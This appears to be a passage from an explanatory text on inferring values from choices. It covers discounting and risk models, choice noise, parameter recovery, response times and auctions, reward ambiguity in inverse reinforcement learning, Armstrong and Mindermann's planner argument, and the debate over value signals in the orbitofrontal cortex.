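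*The relationship between reward and punishment processing and the 5-HT1A receptor* describes a task whose choices vary enough to fit curvature and impatience together. Participants made 200 choices between smaller, sooner amounts and larger, later ones, with amounts from £1 to £100 and delays from a week to a year. On another 20 trials, one option was both larger and sooner, so anyone who turned it down was probably not paying attention. The fitted formula uses a utility that flattens as amounts grow and divides it by 1 + KD, where K has the same role as k.

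A hyperbola often fits choices well. In *Links between autobiographical memory richness and temporal discounting in older adults*, a hyperbola and a logit rule correctly predicted about 94 per cent of participants' choices. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* reports that hyperbolas fitted better than exponentials in every group of participants. But *Temporal and Effort cost Decision-making in Healthy Individuals with Subclinical Psychotic Symptoms* found that a straight line fitted better than either, for both money and food. The line accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance for both rewards, while the hyperbola accounted for about 80 per cent for money and about 60 per cent for food.

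A straight line cannot describe discounting at all delays. A line through the indifference point above would give 40 a value of zero at 60 days and a negative value after that. A line may still be the best summary of a particular range of delays, but a researcher who needs to predict choices at longer delays should prefer a curve that stays above zero, even if it fits the tested range slightly worse.

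### Noise that looks like an attitude to risk

For gambles, researchers often use

V = p × A^α,

where p is the probability of winning an amount A. An α of 1 means that the agent cares only about the average payment, and an α below 1 means that it is risk averse. *Reduced cortical complexity in ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes a fit of this kind, with a logit rule, to choices between a certain $20 and larger, riskier amounts. One of its example gambles is a 47 per cent chance of $84. Anyone indifferent between that gamble and the $20 has an α of about 0.53, close to a square root. If the same curve applies to delayed money, the k of 0.014 is nearer the mark than 0.033. That is a large "if", because people may also weight probabilities unevenly, as Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues found with monkeys, and the formula would then count uneven weighting as curvature.

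Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, used this formula to study hunger. They tested 55 people twice, once straight after lunch and once after four hours without food or drink. On the money trials, participants chose between a certain $2 and one of 25 lotteries, which paid $2 to $50 with a 13 to 75 per cent chance of winning. Similar trials offered food (sweets or crackers) or water instead of money. The researchers also counted how often each person took the lottery, which requires no formula.

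Counting how often a person takes the lottery can make random choices look like risk aversion. Sixteen of the 25 money lotteries pay more than $2 on average, so a person who cares only about averages takes the lottery 64 per cent of the time. Someone who presses buttons at random takes it only 50 per cent of the time.

In another design, the same random pressing looks like a taste for risk. In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015) offered people a choice between a certain $3 and $10 for correctly guessing which of three types of card would come out of a deck. Each type had its own button. When the odds were known, a person guided by average payments would bet on the second or third type on 10 of 32 trials. Someone pressing at random would do so on about 16 and, by the researchers' count, would be classified as risk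 seeking. The researchers acknowledged that simple counts ignore randomness in choice, so they added a logit analysis.

Fitting β alongside α should separate noise from risk attitude, but does so reliably only if the choice rule is right. Levy and colleagues let both numbers differ between the two sessions, so that someone who only chose more erratically when hungry would not automatically appear to have changed attitude. On average, people became more willing to gamble when hungry, but the individual fits showed that people who were very risk averse after lunch became less so, while people who had tolerated risk became more averse to it. Some of this could be error, since a person with an extreme estimate in one session will tend to have a milder one in the next. But hunger also narrowed the spread of estimates across the group, which error of equal size in both sessions would not do.

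The standard models can also predict that a more risk-averse agent will gamble more often, a defect that the economists Nathaniel Wilcox, Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester have examined. In a common utility formula, u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), a higher r means more aversion to risk. Suppose an agent with this utility chooses between 10 for certain and a coin flip between 5 and 30, and β is 100. The logit rule predicts that the agent will take the coin flip 16 per cent of the time if r = 2, 37 per cent if r = 3 and 47 per cent if r = 4. The rate rises because a higher r shrinks the difference between the utilities of the two options, so a fixed amount of noise has more effect on the choice. An r of about 1.58 also gives 37 per cent, so an observer who sees that rate on this one choice cannot tell a moderately cautious agent from an extremely cautious one.

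One remedy is to let r vary from trial to trial instead of adding noise to the utilities. Another, proposed by Wilcox, is to divide each utility difference by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. In this example, dividing by that gap restores the expected order, with more risk-averse agents taking the coin flip less often.

Which theory of choice fits best can depend on how noise is modelled. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a data set that David Buschena and David Zilberman analysed in 2000. Theories that depart from expected utility fitted the data better than expected utility did when Buschena and Zilberman assumed the same amount of noise in every choice, but not when they let the amount vary. Varying noise might also explain some of the monkeys' small violations of the independence axiom.

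### Choices that vary too little or too much

A fit needs choices that are neither perfectly consistent nor random. Suppose a monkey takes cherry on every trial that offers up to 2 ml of apple, and apple on every trial that offers more. A β of 10 fits these choices well, a β of 100 fits them better, and the likelihood keeps rising as β increases. The exchange rate is therefore fairly clear, but the noise parameter β has no finite estimate.

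If the monkey takes cherry on *every* trial, the exchange rate can't be estimated either. The same problem could arise in Levy and colleagues' experiment. In addition to the trials with one kind of reward, they offered a choice between 50 cents for certain and a lottery for food or water, to find out how much money the food or water was worth to each person. The food lotteries for people who had picked chocolate sweets ranged from a 13 per cent chance of 10 sweets to a 75 per cent chance of 80. Assume for simplicity that value rises in proportion to number. Then a person who took every lottery must have valued a sweet at 38 cents or more, and a person who always took the money must have valued it at less than a cent. Any value within the range fits that person's choices equally well, and repeating the same trials would not narrow it. The experimenter would have to offer larger sums to the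 first person and smaller sums to the second.

People in this experiment had to stay in the laboratory for two hours afterwards with only the food and water that their choices had earned them, so they could not take the money and buy sweets outside instead. They typically valued food and water at two or three times the market price, which is reasonable in that position but would be a poor guide to what they pay in a shop.

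Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018) encountered the opposite problem, random choice, in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*. In a similar task with money and chocolate, they could not estimate risk parameters accurately for 3 of 57 participants, who had chosen at random. Excluding such people is sensible, but the remaining estimates then describe only people whose choices fit the model.

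### Fitting simulated agents

A search algorithm will return parameter estimates even when they are meaningless. *Parameter recovery* checks for this by simulating an agent with known parameters, fitting the model to its choices, and comparing the estimates with the true values.

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 agents with different parameters, each choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out on 20 and 80 per cent of plays. Each agent started with no idea which machine was better. After each play, it moved its estimate of that machine's value towards the outcome, at a speed set by a learning rate, and it chose by the softmax rule. The fits recovered β well when it was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both β and the learning rate were worse. When β is very large, increasing it further hardly changes what the agent does, so its choices carry little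 information about the exact value of β.

The simulated parameters should resemble those of real participants. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a careful way to do this for discounting models. The researchers drew 100 combinations of parameters for each model from fits to real people, keeping each person's parameters together, and ran every simulated person through the experiment 100 times. The repetitions show how much the estimates vary when the simulated person's parameters stay the same.

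Researchers should also check whether the recovered parameters correlate with *each other*. If the simulation drew k and the curvature of utility independently, but their estimates rise and fall together, errors in one estimate are offsetting errors in the other. A correlation between impatience and curvature in real participants could then be an artifact of the fitting method.

*Model recovery* applies the same idea to whole formulas. The researcher simulates choices from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to each data set, and counts how often the right model is selected. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* did this for a perceptual and a value-based explanation of why people carry over what they have learned about one stimulus to another. With 120 simulated data sets per model, the method correctly identified the perceptual model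 101 times and the value model 104 times. It was wrong about one time in seven, even though there were only two candidates and one of them was certain to be true. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* found no confusion between its models, which suggests that its task made their predictions differ more.

Wilson and Collins stress that good recovery is a best case, because the simulated agent follows the model and a real monkey doesn't. To test how well the model describes a real agent, the researcher can fit it to some of the agent's choices and predict the rest. This guards against *overfitting*, in which a flexible model captures chance patterns in the data. Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case, a model with one parameter for each choice, set to whatever the agent chose, which fits those choices perfectly but can't predict any others.

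Held-out choices are a fair test between hyperbolic and exponential discounting, particularly if the researcher holds out the longest delays. They are much less useful for detecting an error that affects the whole experiment. If the agent has a systematic bias, such as always favouring the left side, the bias will also affect the held-out choices, and the wrong model may predict them very well.

### Response times, bids and ratings

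The logit rule and Thurstone's both assume that noise is symmetric, so an agent that chooses A over B more than half the time must value A more on average. Without that assumption, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose that A seems better than B by 1 unit on 60 of 100 trials and worse by 3 units on the other 40. The agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time, although A is worth 0.6 units less on average, and an observer who infers that A is worth more cannot detect the mistake from the choices alone.

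Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that an observer can use response times to infer which option an agent values more. People tend to decide faster when the difference in value is larger, which psychologists have found in tasks from comparing numbers to choosing favourite colours. In the example, the agent should therefore choose B quickly and A slowly. If the agent does not choose B much faster than A, B cannot be the better option.

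The exact criterion compares running totals. Let p be the share of trials on which the agent chooses A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that it has made within t seconds. The agent values A at least as much as B if

F_B(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every t.

In other words, the B choices made by any cut-off time never outnumber the A choices made by then. The criterion needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. If a logit model, a probit model or any other model with symmetric noise did generate the data, the criterion still recovers every preference that the full model would have.

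If the observer assumes that the noise is symmetric, response times also help to infer preferences between options that the agent has never chosen between. Suppose an agent chooses C over A on 80 per cent of trials, so that the momentary gap between C and A falls below zero on the other 20 per cent. With symmetric noise, the gap exceeds twice its average equally often, and those trials produce the fastest quarter of the C choices (20 out of 80). The slowest time in that quarter is the time the agent takes when the gap is exactly twice its average. If the corresponding time for C against B is shorter, the average gap between C and B is larger, so the agent should prefer A to B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that comparing mean or median times would not justify this inference.

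The method depends on the link between response speed and value. It tolerates random variation in response times, but some choices could be slower for reasons unrelated to value, such as a picture that takes longer to recognise or a button that is harder to reach.

An auction measures value on a scale more directly. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, a person states the most they would pay for an item. The experimenter then draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the bid. The best strategy is to bid one's true value. If a person values a snack at 60, bidding 80 may force them to buy it for 70, and bidding 40 may make them miss the chance to buy it for 50. A single bid gives a value in money, whereas choices give only an order, and it would take many of them to find an indifference point.

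Bids have their own faults. Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, ran this auction with 20 epilepsy patients, who bid between 0 and 200 New Taiwan dollars for snacks. About 23 per cent of the bids were zero. Because bids cannot go below zero, a zero bid doesn't distinguish a snack that a person finds dull from one that disgusts them, whereas a choice between the two would. Patients also tended to bid more after a high bid than after a low one, although the snacks came in random order, and 25 of 35 healthy people showed the same pattern. This violates the standard fit's assumption that noise is independent from one bid to the next. The size of a bid had no clear relation to the time it took, so response time could not be used to estimate a snack's value in this task. This does not contradict Alós-Ferrer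 and colleagues, whose argument concerns the difference in value between two options, not the value of one.

### Snacks that change value

The fits described so far assume that each option's value stays fixed for the whole session. Researchers tested this assumption by reanalysing an experiment in which 30 people reported how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 snacks. The participants then made 210 choices between pairs of these snacks, with each snack appearing seven times. They chose the snack with the higher reported value on only 64 per cent of trials.

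For 26 of the 30 people, the researchers predicted each choice better from the person's other choices than from their reported values. To check that the method itself did not produce this result, they simulated people whose reported values were correct and whose choices were merely noisy. The reported values predicted better for those simulated people, so the result is evidence against the standard explanation that real people's choices are just noisy.

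The values also seemed to change over time. Sixty of the pairs came up twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. The researchers modeled this change with an algorithm called Reval, which starts with the reported values. After each choice, it raises the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount, δ, lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount, and uses the new values for later trials. The δ that best fitted people's choices averaged 18 cents, so one choice raised the chosen snack's value relative to the rejected one's by about 36 cents on a $3 scale.

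The revised values predicted choices much better than the reported ones, which added no significant predictive power beyond them. The revised values also better explained response times, which the algorithm had not used. Some decisions that had looked hard because the two snacks had similar ratings were in fact quick choices between snacks whose values had diverged.

Reval's revisions could reflect inaccurate initial reports rather than changing values. If someone's true value for a snack was fixed but higher than they reported, they would keep choosing it, and Reval would raise the snack's estimated value towards the true one. The researchers tested this explanation by running the algorithm backwards, from the last trial to the first. If values were fixed, the direction should make no difference, but the fits were worse in reverse. Revised values also outperformed reported ones in data from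 other snack experiments.

It is less clear that choosing a snack makes a person value it more. Someone who craves something salty may choose crisps now and pretzels a few minutes later because the craving has lasted, not because the first choice strengthened it. The researchers built a model in which a person's momentary valuations of a snack carry over from one appearance to the next but aren't affected by choices. When they ran Reval on choices from this model, it produced a positive δ for every simulated participant, much as it had for the real ones. So δ measures how far values seem to shift but doesn't identify the cause.

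If an observer fits fixed values to an agent whose values change, they will mistake some of that change for noise. Suppose A is worth 2 units more than B in the first half of a session and the same as B in the second half, with β at 1 throughout. The agent chooses A 88 per cent of the time in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, or 69 per cent overall. An observer who assumes a constant gap of 1 unit, the average, will estimate β at 0.8 and conclude that the agent is noisier than it is.

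The likelihood of a fixed-value model doesn't depend on the order of the trials, so fitting the model cannot reveal the drift. Testing on held-out trials may miss it too if the researcher picks them at random, because most will be close to fitted trials, when the agent had the same passing cravings. Holding out the end of the session is a better test, and using choices from another day is better still.

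## How different values can produce the same choices

A fitted value function can predict an agent's choices on another day and still be wrong about what the agent values. Choices also depend on what the agent believes and how it plans, and if the observer is wrong about either, the error ends up in the estimated values. The agent may also have chosen without using values at all.

### Mistaken choosers

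The person who was indifferent between 20 now and 40 in 30 days seemed fairly impatient, with a k of 0.033. But suppose this person does not mind waiting and thinks there is only an even chance that the experimenter will pay in a month. If utility is proportional to money, the later payment is worth half of 40, or 20, so the person is indifferent even though k is zero. If the experimenter always pays, the person's belief is mistaken, and an observer who fits the hyperbola will record that mistake as impatience.

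Hausman's argument that choice alone does not determine preference rests on cases like this, in which a difference in belief hides a difference in preference. More choices of the same kind would not distinguish the doubter from the impatient person, because at a delay of 30 days both halve every amount and so respond identically to every offer. If the doubter's confidence falls with delay as 1/(1 + kD), they also respond identically at every other delay.

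Even opposite values can fit the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those tens, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. Either way, calling is rational given her estimate of Bob's hand. An observer could normally tell which motive she has by watching her play when she knows what Bob holds.

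Economists often have no such opportunity, so they assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, an assumption known as rational expectations. Rawat and Rust (2026) call it a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption would misclassify the doubter, whose belief is false. Researchers can also infer beliefs from values they take as known. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. On that assumption, and with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer from the direction of a player's serves how the player thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. If a player also avoids some serves to protect a sore shoulder, researchers will wrongly attribute those choices to the player's beliefs about winning.

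### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In the examples so far, each choice ended when the agent got its drink or its money. Many actions also affect which choices come next, so the agent has to plan. In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The engineer supplies the reward function, which for chess can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who can already do the task. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the observer has only a log of decisions and never sees the reward.

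The observer can keep the logit rule but replaces the utility of each option with the total reward that the agent can expect after taking an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation).

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Economists studying sequences of choices independently developed nearly the same equations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

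Suppose a rat at a junction can turn left into a chamber with 2 ml of juice or right into one with 1 ml. One reward function gives 1 unit for each millilitre the rat drinks and nothing for turning. Another gives 2 units for turning left, 1 for turning right and nothing for drinking. Under both functions, the left route is worth 2 and the right route 1. With the noise parameter set to 1, the predicted chance that the rat turns left is 73 per cent under both.

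There are infinitely many such alternatives. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

leads to the same policy as r. Whatever h adds when the agent enters a situation, it subtracts when the agent leaves, so only the number for the starting point remains, and that is the same for every action. In the rat's case, γ is 1, and h is 2 in the left chamber, 1 in the right chamber and 0 elsewhere. The effect is to move the reward from the drink to the turn that leads to it. An observer who sees only the route can't tell whether the rat values the turn for itself or as a means to the juice.

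Another reward function always fits the agent's choices perfectly, but it only restates the policy. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it in that situation. One reason the choices don't determine the rewards is that there are more rewards to estimate than independent probabilities in the policy. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards but only 20 independent probabilities.

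Equivalent reward functions lead to different choices when the consequences of actions change. If the experimenter swaps the chambers, a rat that values juice will turn left only 27 per cent of the time, while a rat that values left turns will still turn left 73 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The robot failed completely when trained by a method that does not separate reward from the workings of the environment. Another method tries to remove the part of the reward that h could account for, and the robot developed a new crawling gait with the reward this method recovered.

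In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts a culture of inference, whose goal is to understand the world, with a culture of control, whose goal is to act in it. An engineer who wants a robot to reproduce an expert's movements in the same kitchen can use any of the equivalent reward functions. Anyone who wants to know what the expert values, or what the expert would do in a different kitchen, needs to know which reward function is right.

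Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, from choices in two environments if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. For example, the rat values the left route 1 unit more than the right in the first maze, and 1 unit less after the swap. The average of the two gaps is zero, so the rat doesn't care which way it turns, apart from the drinks. Half the difference between the gaps is 1, which is how much more it values the larger drink.

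When researchers can't change the environment, they can assume a value for the reward of one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust cite Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied readers of serialized fiction and assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. This let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. The assumption is sensible, but if it is wrong, the model can fit the reading data perfectly even though its estimated rewards are incorrect. Its predictions about a new pricing scheme may then be wrong too, although some predictions are the same whatever value the researcher assumes.

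### Planners that aim to lose

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since the planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

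Suppose the rat always goes to the larger drink, wherever the experimenter puts it. A rational planner with reward R would do this if R increased with the amount of juice. An anti-rational planner, which always takes the worst action by its own reward function, would do the same with −R, even though the rat would then dislike juice. A planner that ignores reward could contain the instruction to go to the larger drink, and the rat might then value juice, silence or nothing at all. The experimenter can't distinguish these rats by swapping the chambers or changing the maze in any other way, because the planners return the same policy in every situation.

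The logit rule has the same ambiguity. Its probabilities depend only on β(u_A − u_B), so reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves them unchanged. Observers exclude this possibility by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that agents tend to choose what they value. Few people would object to this assumption, but observers do not infer it from the choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot exclude the perverse rats as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Feeding the reward to the planner yields the policy, so the policy can be only slightly more complex than the simplest planner and reward that explain it. Conversely, a short program can turn any policy into a planner and a reward. For example, it can assign a reward of 1 to whatever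 the agent does and 0 to everything else, and pair this with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Such empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The explanation that makes the rat anti-rational is also simple, since it adds only two minus signs to the rational one.

How much this proves depends on what "about as simple" means. If each extra bit of program halves the probability of an explanation, 10 bits make it about a thousand times less probable. In a programming language where the minus signs take 10 bits, simplicity would strongly favour the explanation that the rat likes juice. But in a language where finding a minimum takes less code than finding a maximum, simplicity could favour the explanation that the rat hates juice. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which these operations are short, and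 they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their conclusion still holds, because an observer who chooses a language to get the sensible answer has assumed that answer.

A better objection is that the empty explanations may still contain the agent's goal. For example, if a chess program searches ahead for winning positions, the shortest description of its policy probably contains the rules of chess, the search procedure and the goal of winning. An explanation that gives the program zero reward and puts the whole policy in the planner must still contain all of these, and anyone who read the planner would find the goal there. So the shortest program may show what such an agent is trying to do, even though complexity alone doesn't favour one way of labelling its parts as planner or reward.

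Armstrong and Mindermann would reply that people are less tidy than chess programs. They argue that any sensible division of human behaviour into values and biases contains information that the behaviour alone does not supply. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the division would have to include a reason why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. But Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and variation in how people judge each other's rationality doesn't show that every division matches what happens in the brain equally well. Their own example suggests that some divisions match better than others, because examining the procedure Alice uses to estimate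 Bob's hand could reveal whether she wants his money or his affection, if we can tell what the parts of the procedure stand for.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the observer's problem. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference, because a planner that ignores reward runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't rule out empty explanations, because the observer could still use one in some situations and a different one in the rest. The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a view about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong.

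### Learning the planner

One response is to estimate the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a planner that a computer could adjust gradually to match the demonstrator's behaviour. This sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the adjustable planner was less accurate than an exact one, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of flexibility. The researchers recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the learner needs a starting point, such as the assumption that people are close to rational, or examples where the reward is already known.

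A bias can help an observer infer what an agent values if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021), a paper on reward inference, gives an example in which an agent near a hole could head for either of two rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't reveal which one is. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who wrongly thought this agent was rational would struggle to explain why it went near the hole.

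Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied mathematically how far an agent can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent halves the value of a reward for each step of waiting, and is indifferent between apple juice now and cherry juice two steps away. Cherry must then be worth 4 times as much as apple. An observer who assumes that value falls by only 10 per cent a step will infer that cherry is worth 1.23 times as much. If the agent values orange juice at twice as much as apple, the observer will predict that it prefers orange to cherry when both are available immediately, but the agent will take the cherry. The observer's predictions would be correct as long as the cherry juice stayed two steps away. Offering it at other distances would reveal the error, so a wrong discount factor is much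 easier to detect than an anti-rational planner.

### Choosing without values

*C. elegans* could pass GARP by following the proposed head-bending rule, without comparing bundles. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that people and monkeys may often choose without comparing values either. They define value as a number that gives an option's worth on its own, on a scale common to all options, including food, money and rest. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but claim that it usually doesn't, and that researchers have treated valuation as an axiom when it is a hypothesis.

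Hayden and Niv base their case partly on *heuristics*, simple rules that people use in place of a full calculation. With the priority heuristic, a person compares the options on one attribute and moves on to the next only if that doesn't settle the choice. Hayden and Niv report that this rule reproduces many well-known patterns in choices between gambles, including violations of the independence axiom. In laboratory studies that let people choose what information to see, people tend to compare the options attribute by attribute. If they were working out a total for each option, they would finish with one before looking at the next.

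Suppose someone looking for a flat takes the cheaper of two unless the rents are within 50 of each other, in which case they take the larger. Flat A costs 900 and has 40 square metres, B costs 940 and has 50, and C costs 980 and has 60. This person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so no value function fits. But if the observer only offers pairs whose rents differ by more than 50, a function that depends on rent alone predicts every choice. That function would wrongly predict that the person prefers A to B.

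Some of the evidence described earlier counts against the simplest heuristics. The monkeys that chose between juice gambles gave up a larger possible reward when it became unlikely enough, and the people drinking milkshakes traded one attribute against another along smooth curves. A person who considered only one attribute at a time would not normally produce such curves. But more elaborate heuristics might. Both experiments also used options with two or three attributes that were easy to combine.

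Hayden and Niv also draw on the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed that people construct preferences when asked for them. If people looked up stored values instead, different ways of measuring those values should agree, but they often don't. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied this effect, which they called "coherent arbitrariness", and argued that people can have stable demand curves without stable preferences. A consistency test could miss this, because choices that follow from an arbitrary starting point may still be consistent with each other. The snack experiment in which values seemed to shift after each choice is also easier to understand if people partly work out their preferences as they go. But Hayden and Niv warn that if an observer lets value depend on whatever the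 agent has just done, value can explain any choice and adds nothing to a record of recent events.

Their most specific alternative is that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an *actor–critic* algorithm, a critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over the actions the agent takes there, and an actor stores a weight for each action. The weight goes up when the action brings more reward than the critic estimated and down when it brings less.

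In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the agent starts by choosing at random, the critic comes to expect 2.25 drops. The two best actions exceed this expectation by 0.75, so their weights rise, while the weights of the other two fall. As the agent improves, the expectation rises towards 3, and the action that brings 2 drops falls further below it. If one of the two best actions gains a small lead by chance, the agent takes it more often, and the lead can grow until the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

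An observer who fitted a Bradley–Terry model to this agent would give the third action a far higher score than the fourth, although both bring 3 drops. The weights also don't encode the difference between 1 drop and 3. While the original options remain available, the agent behaves like one that had learned values. But if the experimenter removed the third action, an agent that had learned values would immediately take the fourth, whereas an agent with these final weights would have no reason to prefer the fourth to the first.

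Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) used new pairings of this kind in an experiment. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the latter. Hayden and Niv think that value learning cannot explain this, because an option that sometimes wins is clearly worth more than one that sometimes loses. Policy learning can explain it, because the losing option had been the right choice in its own pair.

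The result doesn't show that people store only policies, because they could make the same choices by learning relative values. Suppose the two winning options gain 1 point on 75 and 25 per cent of trials, and the two losing options lose 1 point on 25 and 75 per cent. The worse winner is worth 0.25 points on average and the better loser −0.25. But if people learn how each option compares with the average of its pair, the worse winner scores −0.25 and the better loser 0.25, so they will choose the loser. Hayden and Niv themselves allow that adjusting values to the range on offer could explain other effects of context. These relative scores are still values, but they don't measure worth on a common scale, so the result does count against fixed values on such a scale.

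### The defence of value

In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher (2022) argues that we should expect inconsistent choices from a brain that computes values. Precise signals use energy, so beyond some point a more exact value is not worth the extra energy. He also thinks that the brain saves energy by adjusting its response to each option according to the others on offer. This could explain why someone might prefer $3 for certain to an even chance of $10 when a worse lottery is also available, but reverse that preference when the worse lottery is removed. On this view, inconsistent choices reflect how coarsely the brain represents values rather than a lack of values. He also cites recordings from the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in which firing rates followed expected utility, not the probability of choosing an option. If the brain stored only tendencies to act, firing rates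 should have followed that probability instead.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, base their argument on the range of advantages and drawbacks that the orbitofrontal cortex combines. Cells there respond to the amount of juice a monkey will get, its probability, the delay and the effort needed. In one experiment, male macaques gave up juice to look at pictures of females, and the cells' activity reflected the exchange rate implied by the monkeys' choices. Rodents' cells do not seem to combine these factors in the same way, since different cells responded to amount and delay.

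In Padoa-Schioppa's experiments, cells that signalled the value of apple juice did so whether the alternative was grape juice or water. An agent that chooses by such values will not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because an option's value doesn't change with the alternative. Hayden and Niv reply that most studies find signals that do depend on the alternatives. In an early experiment, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, which looks like a ranking. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain this as a stable value signal whose sensitivity adjusts to the range of rewards on offer, and say the full adjustment takes at least 10 to 20 trials. This explanation is reasonable for slow changes, but it does not fit easily with Glimcher's account if adding one bad lottery can change a choice at once.

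Lesions provide evidence that does not depend on interpreting firing rates. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made intransitive choices between foods more often than healthy people did. This shows that the region helps keep choices consistent, but damage to a stored policy could have the same effect. A learned policy alone does not so easily explain why animals turn away from a food after a meal of it, as the sated monkeys did. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex greatly reduces this shift, even though it leaves basic food preferences and satiety intact.

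The first choice after the meal is the most informative. An actor that stores only weights must try the food again and find it disappointing before the weights change, whereas an agent that consults the food's current worth can switch immediately. Even an immediate switch would not show that the animal measures food on the same scale as rest or safety, which is the part of the value hypothesis that Hayden and Niv most doubt.

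## Features of the options that move choices without being valued

Even an agent that values everything on a single scale can favor the brightest option or the first one listed. An observer who fits a value function to its choices will mistake this bias for value unless they have varied brightness or order independently of the options.

### The first slot on the list

Suppose an agent chooses between two items on a list. Item 1 is worth 0.5 units more to it than item 2, and the noise parameter is 1. Being listed first also adds 1.0 to the log odds that the agent chooses an item. When item 1 comes first, the log odds in its favour are 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and the agent chooses it 82 per cent of the time. When item 1 comes second, the log odds are 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the agent chooses it 38 per cent of the time.

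An observer who always lists item 1 first will estimate the gap at 1.5, three times its true size. The observer can't detect this error by running more trials or testing on held-out choices, because item 1 comes first in those too. An observer who uses both orders will find that the log odds of choosing item 1 are 1.5 when it is listed first and −0.5 when it is listed second. Their average is the true gap, 0.5, and half their difference is the effect of the slot, 1.0.

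Averaging the percentages doesn't work as well. The agent chooses item 1 in 60 per cent of all trials, which implies a gap of only 0.4. The observer gets the order of the items right but treats the effect of the first slot as random noise, which makes the agent look less sensitive to value than it is.

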